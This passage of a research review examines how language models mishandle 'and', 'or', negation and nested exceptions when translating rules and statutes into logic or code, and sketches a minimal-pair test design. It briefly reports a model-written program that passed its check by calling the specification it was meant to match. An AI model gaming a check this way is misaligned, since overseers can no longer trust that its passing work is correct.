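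The translation scores are totals, so we can't compare the models' errors with the students' errors sentence by sentence. On the Grade Grinder sentences, GPT-4o-mini failed about 17% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 15%. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same sentence less than 3% of the time, but both failed on 9%. The reference formulas for this material appear sound, so the overlap suggests that some sentences are hard for both models. Brunello and colleagues don't report how those sentences are worded.

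### Errors with "not"

The clearest connective errors in the Udine paper are in the reference formulas, not in the models' answers. An appendix lists FOLIO sentences for which o3-mini's correct translation was marked wrong because of an error in the reference formula. Four of them involve a negation. The table shows only the incorrect part of each formula.

| Wording | Reference formula | o3-mini's formula |
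|---|---|---|
| not beneficial to people and also not an apple | `not (beneficial and apple)` | `(not beneficial) and (not apple)` |
| neither an entrepreneur nor a person who hates working for others | `(not entrepreneur) or (not hates it)` | `(not entrepreneur) and (not hates it)` |
| students not in summer camp | `in summer camp` | `not in summer camp` |
| each building is tall | `not tall` | `tall` |

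The first two reference formulas contain the same mistake in different forms. By De Morgan's laws, each means "not both", but its sentence means "neither". The experts who built FOLIO made the same error here that the Bochum students made with "neither ... nor" and "none of". In both sentences the negated part follows an "if", so the faulty formula makes the rule apply too widely. The Zuckerberg sentence says that if Mark Zuckerberg neither is an entrepreneur nor hates working for others, he is not averse to risk. Under the reference formula, that conclusion follows even if he is an entrepreneur, as long as he doesn't hate working for others.

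These examples show that o3-mini can avoid a common human error, but not how often it makes that error, because the researchers selected cases where the reference formula was wrong and the model was right.

In another example on the list, the reference formula lacks brackets. The formula for "A musician can be a singer or a writer" is `there is an x such that musician(x) and singer(x) or writer(x)`. Since "and" binds more tightly than "or", any writer makes this true, even one who isn't a musician. The model's version, `for every x, if musician(x), then singer(x) or writer(x)`, keeps "singer" and "writer" together as the two options for a musician.

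There is some evidence that smaller models do misplace "not". Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, describe a system in which a model breaks a sentence into clauses and translates them one at a time. They tested it with open models of up to 27 billion parameters and looked at what went wrong. The sentence "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" should become:

`(not student) and (not likes coffee)`

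Instead, the models sometimes treated "not" as the main operator and put the "and" inside its scope, as students do with "neither ... nor". The sentence about Alice contains no "neither", so the mistake doesn't depend on that word. Putra and colleagues say the mistake happened "occasionally" but give no count.

Negations inside words also caused errors in the system. Given "John is unable to walk", a model sometimes extracted a "not" and rewrote the rest as "John is not unable to walk". It then found another negation in the new sentence, and the process never ended. "Unaware" and "inconsistent" caused similar errors.

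One of the paper's own examples contains such an error. The sentence describes Rina as either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who is aware of it. The printed formula is `(student and aware) or (not student and not aware)`, which reverses her awareness in both halves. Legal rules contain many words that, like "unaware", carry negation in a prefix, such as "ineligible", "unmarried" and "incomplete". A test that includes negation only as the separate word "not" would miss errors with these words.

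We can learn little about connectives from the overall scores in this study. Putra and colleagues used the same indirect method as FOLIO's creators, checking whether the formulas led to the right label. Their system produced well-formed formulas in 66% to 99% of cases on FOLIO, but the right label in only 26% to 40%. Guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so the accuracy figures are too close to chance to show which models handle negation better.

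### Nested formulas

If models have trouble with brackets, their accuracy should fall as formulas become more deeply nested. *∀uto∃val* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 19,000 randomly generated formulas that contained only "and", "or" and "not". A model described each formula in English, then turned the description back into a formula without access to the earlier conversation. A program compared the result with the original. Because the formulas were new, the models could not have memorized the answers.

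Accuracy fell sharply as nesting increased for all six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models had much less trouble with long formulas that followed a fixed pattern, in which "and" joins a series of brackets and each bracket contains three conditions joined by "or":

`(A or not B or C) and (not A or C or D) and ...`

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet handled the fixed-pattern formulas well. These formulas use the same three connectives as the random ones, so the connectives alone can't explain the drop on the random formulas. Irregular nesting seems to be the main difficulty. However, the comparison slightly favours the fixed pattern because the researchers had used it to refine their prompts.

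The test can't show whether a model failed to describe the formula or failed to read the description. English doesn't use brackets for grouping, so the description has to express the grouping in words. If it says "A or B and C", the original grouping is lost before the second translation begins. Two mistakes can also cancel out, making a faulty pair of translations look correct. Karia and colleagues report the share of successful round trips, but not which connective or bracket changed.

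They also found that the models did worse when formulas with quantifiers used real English verbs and names instead of invented symbols. A benchmark that uses abstract conditions such as A and B may therefore overestimate how well a model translates real rules.

### Engineering rules in Python

The studies described above tested logical formulas, but many rules are translated into program code. In *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Logical Programs via LLMs*, Górski, Wysocki and colleagues (2025) had seven open models turn statements about vehicles into Python functions. In one task, each statement gave a range, such as "A vehicle operates for between 2 and 10 hours per day". In the other, each statement compared two values, such as the loads on two axles. Each function had to return "true" only if the vehicle met every condition in the prompt.

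Nearly all the Python code ran without syntax errors, but the share of functions that gave correct results on the first attempt varied from 23% to 100% for ranges and from 2% to 96% for comparisons. Llama3-70B did best on both tasks, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

We can't learn much from these results about how models handle "and" and "or". Every rule required all of its conditions, so a model that always used "and" would have chosen the right connective every time. Górski and colleagues mention wrong numbers of arguments, undefined variables and missing conditions among the errors, but they don't count the errors by type. Their example of faulty logic is `X2 <= X1` in place of `X1 >= X2`, which they describe as a reversed order of arguments, but the two expressions mean the same thing, so this is not an error.

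Their test data also miss some errors. To check a function, the researchers moved one value out of range at a time and kept the others normal. This catches a function that uses "or" instead of "and", since one bad value should be enough for a "false". But for a rule with two conditions, it doesn't catch a function that uses `A if and only if B` instead of `A and B`. The two formulas differ only when both conditions fail, and no test case contains two bad values. The faulty function would pass every test but accept a vehicle that is both overloaded and speeding.

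### Queries on tables

A database query has to select the right rows and apply its steps in the right order. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested both skills with an invented query language of ten functions. The models had to learn the language from examples in the prompt. Each of the 323 questions required combining several functions.

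When the prompt included a simple example of each function the model needed, the error rate ranged from 1.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for DeepSeek-2.5. Xu and Wang sorted the 107 errors recorded across the five models into six types. In 61 of the errors, the model chose the wrong function. In another 18, the query's structure didn't match the question, for example because a step used the wrong intermediate result or came in the wrong order.

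Those 18 are the closest to scope errors. Suppose a question asks which of the ten oldest residents have a low income. A query that first selects residents with a low income and then takes the ten oldest returns a different list. It contains the right steps, just as a structural misformalization contains the right conditions. But none of the six types is a confusion of "and" with "or", so the counts don't show how often a model would join two filters wrongly in an ordinary database language.

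### Totals and directions of error

Only Putra and colleagues describe models repeatedly getting connectives wrong in the same direction, among the researchers here, and they don't measure how often it happens. The reversed conditional in MALLS is a single case from GPT-4. The audit, the Udine experiment and the studies by Karia, Górski and their colleagues report totals for models, while Xu and Wang count errors in categories that don't separate connectives.

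The evidence on "neither" is mixed. Small models sometimes put "and" inside a negation, as students do, but o3-mini correctly translated two such sentences that FOLIO's experts had got wrong. None of these results shows a preference for "and" or "or" in plain lists.

The prediction that "only if" will cause more errors than "if" is easier to test. The Grade Grinder material includes sentences of this kind, and o3-mini's accuracy was .94, so it got about ten of the 159 wrong in each run. Sorting the incorrect formulas from o3-mini and the weaker models by the wording of the original sentence would show whether the models make errors on the same wordings as students.

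## How models handle "unless" and nested exceptions in laws and policies

None of these translation benchmarks includes separate results for "unless". Most of the evidence on exceptions comes from tests with laws and policies. In some of these tests, a model reads a rule and the facts of a case and decides the case itself. In others, it writes a program for the rule, and a computer runs the program on the facts.

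In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) had models solve the same 100 tax cases both by writing programs and by answering directly. OpenAI's o3 got 75 right with programs and 56 without, while GPT-5 got 53 right with programs and 76 without.

A program with a misplaced exception repeats the mistake for every resident in the same position, but a reviewer can find the error by reading the code. If the model decides a case itself, a wrong decision doesn't show which condition it mishandled.

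### Applying: a requirement, an exemption and an override

The most detailed results on nested exceptions come from models that apply rules. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight models on rules of the form "A is required UNLESS B applies, UNLESS C overrides B". They published the study through Aethis, which sells a rule engine as an alternative to letting models decide such cases.

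Let A mean that a person meets the requirement, B that an exemption applies to them, and C that something cancels the exemption. The person passes if `A or (B and not C)` is true. The table compares this formula with two simpler ones, one that leaves out the exemption and one that leaves out only the cancellation.

| A | B | C | Correct: `A or (B and not C)` | Exemption ignored: `A` | Override ignored: `A or B` |
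|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | pass | pass | pass |
| true | true | false | pass | pass | pass |
| true | false | true | pass | pass | pass |
| true | false | false | pass | pass | pass |
| false | true | true | fail | fail | pass |
| false | true | false | pass | fail | pass |
| false | false | true | fail | fail | fail |
| false | false | false | fail | fail | fail |

The three formulas agree in six of the eight rows. A test needs to include one person who fails the requirement but has a valid exemption, and another whose exemption the override cancels.

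The study's hardest rules add one more level. Under an invented Spacecraft Crew Certification Act, crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Veterans with at least 1,000 hours are exempt in every case:

`ready = (500 hours and licence) or (60 or over and not orbital) or 1,000 hours`

A reader might instead think that the veteran clause only cancels the restriction on orbital missions:

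`ready = (500 hours and licence) or (60 or over and (not orbital or 1,000 hours))`

Joining four clauses with L4's `UNLESS` would produce the second formula, because L4 groups such chains to the right. The first formula matches the Act, because veterans are exempt at any age. The two formulas give different results for a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence.

### Applying: the results in March and April 2026

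The benchmark has 225 scenarios in four domains. Two cover requirements for British citizenship, with 56 scenarios on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English. The other two use invented texts, with 68 scenarios on the spacecraft law and 58 on a construction insurance policy. The models received the full rules and a structured list of facts and had to decide whether the person was eligible or the claim was covered. In the main runs, they answered each scenario three times, and the majority answer counted.

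Not every model took every part. The leading models made no errors on the two citizenship requirements, which offer alternative routes but no deep chains of exceptions. The spacecraft and insurance rules were harder:

| Model (applying) | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not retested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
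| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | not retested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 additional scenarios. In March, the models' only errors were turning away people who qualified and rejecting valid claims.

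The individual cases in the next table give some idea of what went wrong. Everyone listed is eligible. The second column shows the result under the mistaken formula, in which veterans qualify only if they are 60 or over. The other columns show how many of three answers were correct.

| Person | Mistaken formula | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aged 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital mission | refused | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
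| aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | refused | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital mission | refused | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| aged 60, 999 hours, with licence, orbital mission | eligible | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Simpson and colleagues conclude that most of the models treated the veteran exemption as dependent on age. That would be a scope error, and it fits Opus 4.6's answers in the first three rows but not the fourth. The person in the fourth row has a licence and more than 500 hours, so they need no exemption, but Opus 4.6 refused them as if losing the exemption also disqualified them under the ordinary rule. Sonnet 4.6 accepted the young veteran on an orbital mission but refused the one on a suborbital mission, so the two models seem to have made different mistakes. No people answered these questions, so we can't compare the models' errors with human ones.

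The researchers gave Opus 4.6 each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed ten more times, and it got all 70 wrong, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped.

Yet in April, with the same prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 missed only one spacecraft case, so it must have answered at least six of the seven correctly. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse over the same period. Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to unannounced updates by the model providers, which is plausible, but they could infer this only from the answers. Whatever the cause, a score from March was a poor guide to the same product in April, and anyone who relies on such a score needs to record the date and repeat the test.

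### Applying: a prompt that granted too much

To address the March errors, the researchers added to the prompt an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently and a warning about chains of exceptions. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 wrongly refused four people instead of seven, but it also accepted 20 people who did not qualify. Its accuracy on the spacecraft cases fell from 90% to 65%.

In some of the new errors, the model exempted older people on orbital missions, which matches the "override ignored" column of the truth table. Other errors had little to do with exceptions, such as accepting people with 499 flight hours, one short of the minimum, and people whose medical certificates had expired. The instruction seems to have made the model generally more lenient rather than better at following the structure of the rule.

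GPT-5.4 made one error with the new prompt, compared with none before. Simpson and colleagues tested only this one detailed prompt, so others may not have the same drawback. They plan to test worked examples, self-criticism and a step-by-step breakdown of the rule, but had not done so by July. A test of any such prompt needs to include people who should be refused as well as people with valid exemptions, because this prompt would have looked like an improvement if tested only on the second group.

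### Applying: how much weight the Aethis study can bear

Aethis has a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable and that its engine is reliable. The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but this was almost guaranteed, since the expected answers came from the same formal rules that the engine used. It also received those rules ready-made, while the models had to work from the text. The perfect score shows that the engine executes formulas consistently, but not that anyone can translate a law into the right formula, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge.

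The choice of cases also favours the engine. The researchers added 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, so a score of 61 out of 68 isn't an estimate of accuracy on ordinary statutes. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance specialist checked the answers.

In one of the later insurance cases, the policy normally excludes damage that builders cause in order to reach a defective part, but restores this cover for projects worth at least £100 million. The disputed case involves a £200 million project that fails an earlier condition for cover, so on the authors' reading the clause restoring cover never applies. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all answered that the policy covered the damage. The policy's commentary does describe this gap in cover, but a specialist should confirm the intended reading before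 anyone counts these answers as errors.

On the same 20 difficult cases, GPT-5.4 made that one error at its default setting, where it answered immediately, and none when the researchers made it reason briefly first. A difference of one case is only weak evidence that reasoning helps. One of GPT-5.4's March errors can also be explained more simply by a misread threshold than by a failure with exceptions. It denied cover for a project worth exactly £500 million, although the threshold was "at least" that amount, but allowed it for an otherwise identical project worth £800 million.

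Simpson and colleagues also withdrew a finding from earlier versions of the paper, that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 insurance cases right at low reasoning effort. When they repeated the test, it got all 11 right, and they found no script to reproduce the original figure. A separate fault in their test software had cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers, which lowered its reported score on those cases from 64% to 27%. These corrections are a reason for caution about the March figures, but they also count in the researchers' favour, as does their decision to publish the scenarios and to report that newer models had caught up with the engine.

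The paper includes one test in which a model helped to write the rules, using nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. One model drafted formal rules from each task description, another extracted the facts, and the engine combined them. This system got 900 of 949 cases right. On hearsay, it got 45 of 47 right, compared with 35 for Sonnet 4.6 answering directly. But the researchers had chosen hearsay and two other tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while refining the rules. On the six randomly chosen tasks, the system's lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. None of these scores measures exceptions separately from other conditions.

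### Writing: programs that run and give wrong answers

Some mistakes in model-written programs are easy to catch because the program crashes. A silent semantic error is harder to catch because the program runs and its output looks reasonable, even though the program encodes a different rule from the original.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes three such errors in four translations. The January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 translated the four rules from English into Wolfram Language, a programming language for symbolic computation. Wiles accepted the three faulty programs at the time and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper.

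One rule required anyone who wasn't wearing a tie or who was blond to leave the room. The model represented the "or" correctly, but the function that checked the rule returned "true" for everybody, an error that checking only the "or" would have missed. The right answer was "true" in three of the four test cases, so the results looked fine. The fourth was Alice, who was wearing a tie and wasn't blond, and the program wrongly sent her out.

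Another rule required a manager's secretary to write in the diary anything the manager was obliged to do. The program checked whether the task was on a list but not who had to do it. It created an obligation in Dave's case, although the model had written in a comment that there should be none because Dave was not a manager. This is a structural misformalization because a condition of the rule has no effect on the result. The third silent error was a wrong measurement, because the program ignored altitude when calculating the distance between two satellites.

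Four sentences from one session are too few to estimate an error rate, the model is long obsolete, and none of the sentences contained an exception clause. The case is still useful because it shows how a silent error can get past both a model's own tests and an attentive author.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes early experiments, from June 2024 to February 2025, with the US benefits programs SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. In the experiment on writing code, the researchers used GPT-4o and judged the programs qualitatively for accuracy, logical consistency and coverage of the policy. They found that models converted policies into code better when the logic was simple and the prompt was detailed, and that complex rules still needed human oversight. The report adds little detail about exceptions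 and gives no rate of exception or scope errors.

In a companion experiment on a task closer to applying rules, GPT-4o and two older chatbots answered questions about eligibility. Their answers to questions asking for all of a programme's criteria scored 90% for relevance but only 40% for completeness. A relevant answer that leaves out a criterion can mislead in the same way as a program that leaves out an exception. The scores don't show how many of the missing criteria were exceptions.

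With the tax cases, we can count the programs that ran but gave wrong answers. The cases come from SARA, a dataset built on nine sections of the US federal tax code that its creators edited to remove ambiguity. For each case, the model had to write the relevant law and the facts in Prolog, and the program had to calculate the exact tax owed.

| Model | Applying: right / wrong | Writing: right / wrong / no answer | Share of answers from programs that were wrong |
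|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 44% |

For the first three models, about a fifth of the programs that produced an answer got the tax wrong. A user who trusted any program that ran would have accepted these wrong answers.

Jurayj and colleagues also had each model write two programs for a case and accepted the result only if both gave the same amount. With o3, this left 65 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. In those nine cases, both programs gave the same wrong amount, which suggests that some of the model's errors are not random slips. But a misread fact or an arithmetic mistake could have caused them as easily as a misplaced exception. In their main results, the researchers count right, wrong and missing answers but do not sort them by connective,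 scope or exception.

### Writing: where exception errors disappear in the counts

A larger benchmark, *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026), does sort the errors, but it doesn't isolate those involving exceptions. It contains 6,232 tasks about US taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. Dou, Brena and colleagues tested models including o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the hardest tasks. The models either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program.

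The best result on the hard tax calculations was 44%, from o3 writing programs without examples in the prompt. With examples, its score fell to 15%. On baggage fees, examples raised o3's score from 19% to 91%. A model can reuse the structure of a correct program from the prompt when the rules stay the same from case to case, but this can't fully explain the difference, because both the airline rules and the tax rules stay the same.

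These scores are of little use for judging performance on ordinary cases because the researchers deliberately selected hard ones. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every problem, looked for cases with at least one failure and had people review them. This selection also makes comparisons between models unreliable. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.2 on most of the hard sets, but the researchers had used GPT-5.2's failures to choose the tasks and not GPT-5.1's, which would put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage even if the models were equally good. This weakens their conclusion that stronger general reasoning doesn't directly lead to better results on these tasks.

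The researchers compared the models' programs with the reference programs for the tasks that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. The table gives the causes of failure for programs written without examples. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Rules (writing) | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic or threshold | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
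| Tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | none | none | 22.7% |

The "wrong rule" category covers programs that use the wrong statute or subsection, or that misinterpret who is eligible. A program that leaves out an exception would probably fall into this category, along with one that relies on an unrelated law. The figures therefore don't show how many failures involved an exception, a connective or a bracket.

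Some of the "wrong facts" may also look like exception errors to a user. A model might write the exception to the resident's grant correctly but omit the fact that she already receives another grant. Prolog's default negation treats a fact it can't prove as false, so the program would award her the grant, just as if the exception were missing.

The scoring can also miss faulty exceptions. Each program decides only one case and counts as correct if it gives the expected answer. For a resident who qualifies and has no other grant, a program without the exception gives the same answer as a correct one. The researchers used o3 to generate the reference programs and kept those that gave the expected answer. Experts checked only a sample, so a reference program can also lack an exception that its own case doesn't trigger.

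In *DAR*, a June 2026 follow-up on applying rules, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put each statute in a file that the model could search, instead of placing the whole text in the prompt. This matters for exceptions, which often appear far from the rule they limit. With the better of the two main sets of tools, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. The score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. The tools also let the models run Python for the arithmetic, so the scores don't separate that benefit from any improvement in finding exceptions.

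### Writing: one exception in Korean company law

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* is the most recent of these tests and comes closest to measuring the effect of a single exception. On 8 and 9 November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B wrote Python functions to decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. The study compared the results with 10,901 annual disclosures in which listed companies had stated their own status.

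A company normally counts as small or medium if it stays below certain size limits. One that outgrows them keeps its status for a three-year grace period. When Korea changed the limits in 2015, a transitional provision protected until 31 March 2018 the companies that had qualified under the old rules. It also excluded these companies from counting as small or medium under the grace-period rule.

It is unclear how long that last exclusion lasts. If it lasts only as long as the protection, a company that is still too large in April 2018 can begin a three-year grace period. If it is permanent, the company loses its status at once. The author found no court ruling or official interpretation that settled the question, and chose the permanent reading for the reference program. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual disclosures, and 130 of those fit the permanent reading.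 This supports the author's choice but does not prove it, because the companies were describing their own status and may also have misread the law.

Leaving out an entire exception may barely change a program's overall score. Over the whole period, the author's own program agreed with 87.8% of the disclosures without the transitional provision and 88.9% with it. The gap was wider in the years when the protection applied, when adding the provision, together with a rule that allows only one grace period, raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

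The models' programs show the same pattern. The table gives the average results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Covered companies" are those the transitional provision protected from 2015 to 2018. The basic list of provisions leaves out the transitional one.

| Text given to Gemini (writing) | All companies, agreement with author's program | All companies, agreement with disclosures | Covered companies, agreement with author's program | Covered companies, agreement with disclosures |
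|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the required provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 82.2% |
| basic list | 96.8% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 77.7% |
| no legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

A faithful translation of an incomplete set of provisions will still give wrong results. Leaving the exception out of the prompt lowers agreement with the author's program by about 2 percentage points across all companies, but by 7 points for the companies the exception protects. For those companies, prompting with the basic list of provisions produces slightly lower agreement than providing no text at all.

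Supplying the exception doesn't guarantee a correct program either. When Gemini was given exactly the required provisions, its programs' agreement with the author's program on covered companies ranged from 73.5% to 100%. Some of the disagreement may come from the ambiguous exclusion, because a program that used the other reading would differ from the author's in the final year. The study's main results don't break down the errors by connective or scope, so they don't show how many programs attached the exclusion to the wrong part of the rule.

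Including the missing text also helped some models more than others. For covered companies in 2015, the programs by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5% of the disclosures when the prompt included the transitional provision, and with 34.8% when it did not. But in the study's planned comparison, no selection of provisions worked better across all four models, partly because some programs reached the right result in a different way.

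The model wrote one of these programs from the current law alone, without the transitional provision. The input included a field for whether a company had qualified before 2015, and the program used it to start the ordinary three-year grace period. The protected companies therefore kept their status through 2017, as they should have, but under the wrong rule. On the author's reading, the two rules give different results from 2018 onwards, so a test covering only earlier years would miss the error.

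## Building a test that isolates connective errors

None of the studies of laws and policies counts how often a model writes "or" instead of "and", or attaches an exception to the wrong part of a rule. To count these errors, an evaluator needs sentences that leave little room for other mistakes. Short invented rules, like the one about the resident's grant, work better than real statutes because the evaluator can change one word at a time.

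### Fixing the reading, the vocabulary and the instructions

The evaluator first writes the intended reading of each rule as a reference formula. Rules that readers still interpret differently belong in a separate test, because in this one a model that chose another reading would appear to have made a connective error.

As in the experiment by Brunello and colleagues, the model then receives a fixed list of conditions, such as `over_65` and `low_income`. The list prevents mistakes unrelated to connectives. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) let models choose their own conditions for 303 logic problems. In a problem about "a design by Max", DeepSeek-R1 used a condition meaning that Max adores the design. A second model checking the translations missed the mistake.

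The vocabulary must not reveal how the conditions fit together. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model write a formal specification of a clinical trial's eligibility criteria and another write a program to match it. When both received the same list of facts, the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each worked directly from the text instead, the program passed for only 59.3% of 91 documents, even when the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, filled both roles.

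Part of that disagreement may come from the prompts, since one called for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent. A connective test should therefore use the same instructions throughout. These instructions can also settle points that readers interpret differently, such as whether "or" allows both options and whether the rule fully defines who qualifies. Maji's results don't show how often models confuse "and" with "or", because the study covered only numerical limits and joined them all with "and".

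### Writing sentence pairs

The test mainly uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small way. In the pairs below, that difference changes the correct formula. A, B, C and D have the same meanings as in the running rule.

| What changes | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" or "or" | A resident qualifies if she is over 65 and has a low income. | A resident qualifies if she is over 65 or has a low income. | `A and B`, `A or B` |
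| position of "either" | A resident qualifies if she either is over 65 and has a low income or is disabled. | A resident qualifies if she is over 65 and either has a low income or is disabled. | `(A and B) or C`, `A and (B or C)` |
| "if" or "unless" | A resident qualifies if she receives another grant. | A resident qualifies unless she receives another grant. | `D`, `not D` |
| reach of the exception | Residents qualify if they are over 65 or disabled. Neither route is open to those with another grant. | Residents qualify if they are over 65 or disabled. The second route is not open to those with another grant. | `(A or C) and not D`, `A or (C and not D)` |

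A model that joins everything with "and", regardless of the connective in the sentence, gets half of the "and" and "or" sentences right. If the sentences are scored in pairs, and a pair counts as correct only when both formulas are, the model scores zero.

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to test grammar. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes the BLiMP benchmark as a set of 67,000 such pairs, where a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one. In a pair that differs only in the connective, both sentences are acceptable English, and each has its own correct translation into code.

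Research on code generation more often uses changes that should make no difference. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) mentions ReCode, a benchmark with more than 30 such changes, including renamed variables and reformatted comments. These changes test whether irrelevant details distract a model, but a model that ignored connectives could still pass. For *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Those tasks test how a model handles a defective description, whereas a connective pair needs two clear descriptions with different correct answers.

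### Varying the sentences

The order of the conditions can hide a grouping error. Suppose a model always groups from left to right. For "is over 65 and has a low income, or is disabled", this gives the correct formula, `(A and B) or C`. But if the rule is written as "is disabled, or is over 65 and has a low income", the same habit gives `(C or A) and B`, which is wrong. Code without brackets is correct for both orders, because "and" binds more tightly than "or", but it fails when the rule means `A and (B or C)`. The test needs all three cases to expose both left-to-right grouping and missing brackets.

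Negation should vary independently of the connective, which takes four versions of a sentence:

| | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| without "not" | has both a job and a scholarship: `A and B` | has a job or a scholarship: `A or B` |
| with "not" | does not have both a job and a scholarship: `not (A and B)` | does not have a job or a scholarship: `not (A or B)` |

*Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) describes a similar design for the phrase "let alone". "Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "could" is not. Two more versions replace "let alone" with "and" to show whether changing "couldn't" to "could" causes trouble by itself. Similarly, if a model fails only on the bottom right cell of the table, it can handle "not" and "or" separately but not together. The test should also include sentences that put the negation inside a word, as in "ineligible"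 or "unmarried".

Nesting depth is easy to confuse with length. The rule `A and B and C and not D` has the same four conditions as the running rule but needs no brackets, so comparing the two changes the nesting while keeping the number of conditions constant.

Familiar content can help a model guess the connective. Most people would expect a driver to need both a licence and insurance, so a model could write "and" without using the rule's wording. The evaluator can add a surprising version of the rule, in which a licence or insurance is enough, and a neutral version about invented objects. If the model writes "and" for the surprising version but translates the neutral one correctly, the familiar content about drivers probably caused the error.

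Word order, negation, depth and familiarity each have two versions, so every rule has 16 variants, or 32 sentences counting both connectives. Twenty rules would produce 640 sentences. An evaluator who can't test that many can use a different subset of variants for each rule, as long as each chosen variant is tested with both connectives.

### Checking for equivalence

The evaluator then uses a solver such as Z3 to check whether each answer is equivalent to the reference formula. If it isn't, the solver returns an input on which the two give different results.

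A short script can do the same for a rule with four conditions by running the model's code on all 16 combinations. This soon becomes impractical for longer rules, but a solver doesn't have to list every combination. Badhera, Purohit and Taruna (2012), in *Fault Based Techniques for Testing Boolean Expressions*, mention flight software with 30 or more conditions in one expression, which means over a billion combinations.

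The evaluator should report unusable answers separately instead of dropping them. Maji excluded 13 of 96 documents for one pair of models, for reasons such as type errors and empty specifications, but none for another pair. If the hardest sentences cause most of the unusable answers, excluding them inflates the score of the model that produces the most.

The model's code must also have no access to the reference formula. One program in Maji's experiment passed by calling the specification it was supposed to match.

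### Five errors in the running rule

The running rule, `((A and B) or C) and not D`, shows how much the choice of cases matters. The table lists five plausible errors and the number of cases, out of 16, in which each gives a wrong result.

| Error | Faulty formula | Wrong cases | Effect | Chosen case that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B" for "A and B" | `((A or B) or C) and not D` | 2 | pays too many | only A is true |
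| wrong grouping | `(A and (B or C)) and not D` | 2 | pays too few | only C is true |
| exception attached only to C | `(A and B) or (C and not D)` | 2 | pays too many | A, B and D are true |
| exception dropped | `(A and B) or C` | 5 | pays too many | A, B and D are true |
| exception coded as an alternative ground | `((A and B) or C) or D` | 8 | pays too many | A, B and D are true |

Five cases drawn at random, with replacement, have a 51% chance of missing any given error in the first three rows, since each of those errors shows up in only 2 of the 16 cases and (14/16)⁵ is about 0.51. They have only about an 8% chance of catching all five errors. A 95% chance of catching one particular error that shows up in two cases requires 23 random draws, more than the total number of cases.

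Three chosen cases are enough to catch every error in the table:

- A disabled resident who is not over 65, doesn't have a low income and has no other grant should qualify. The formula with the wrong grouping refuses her.
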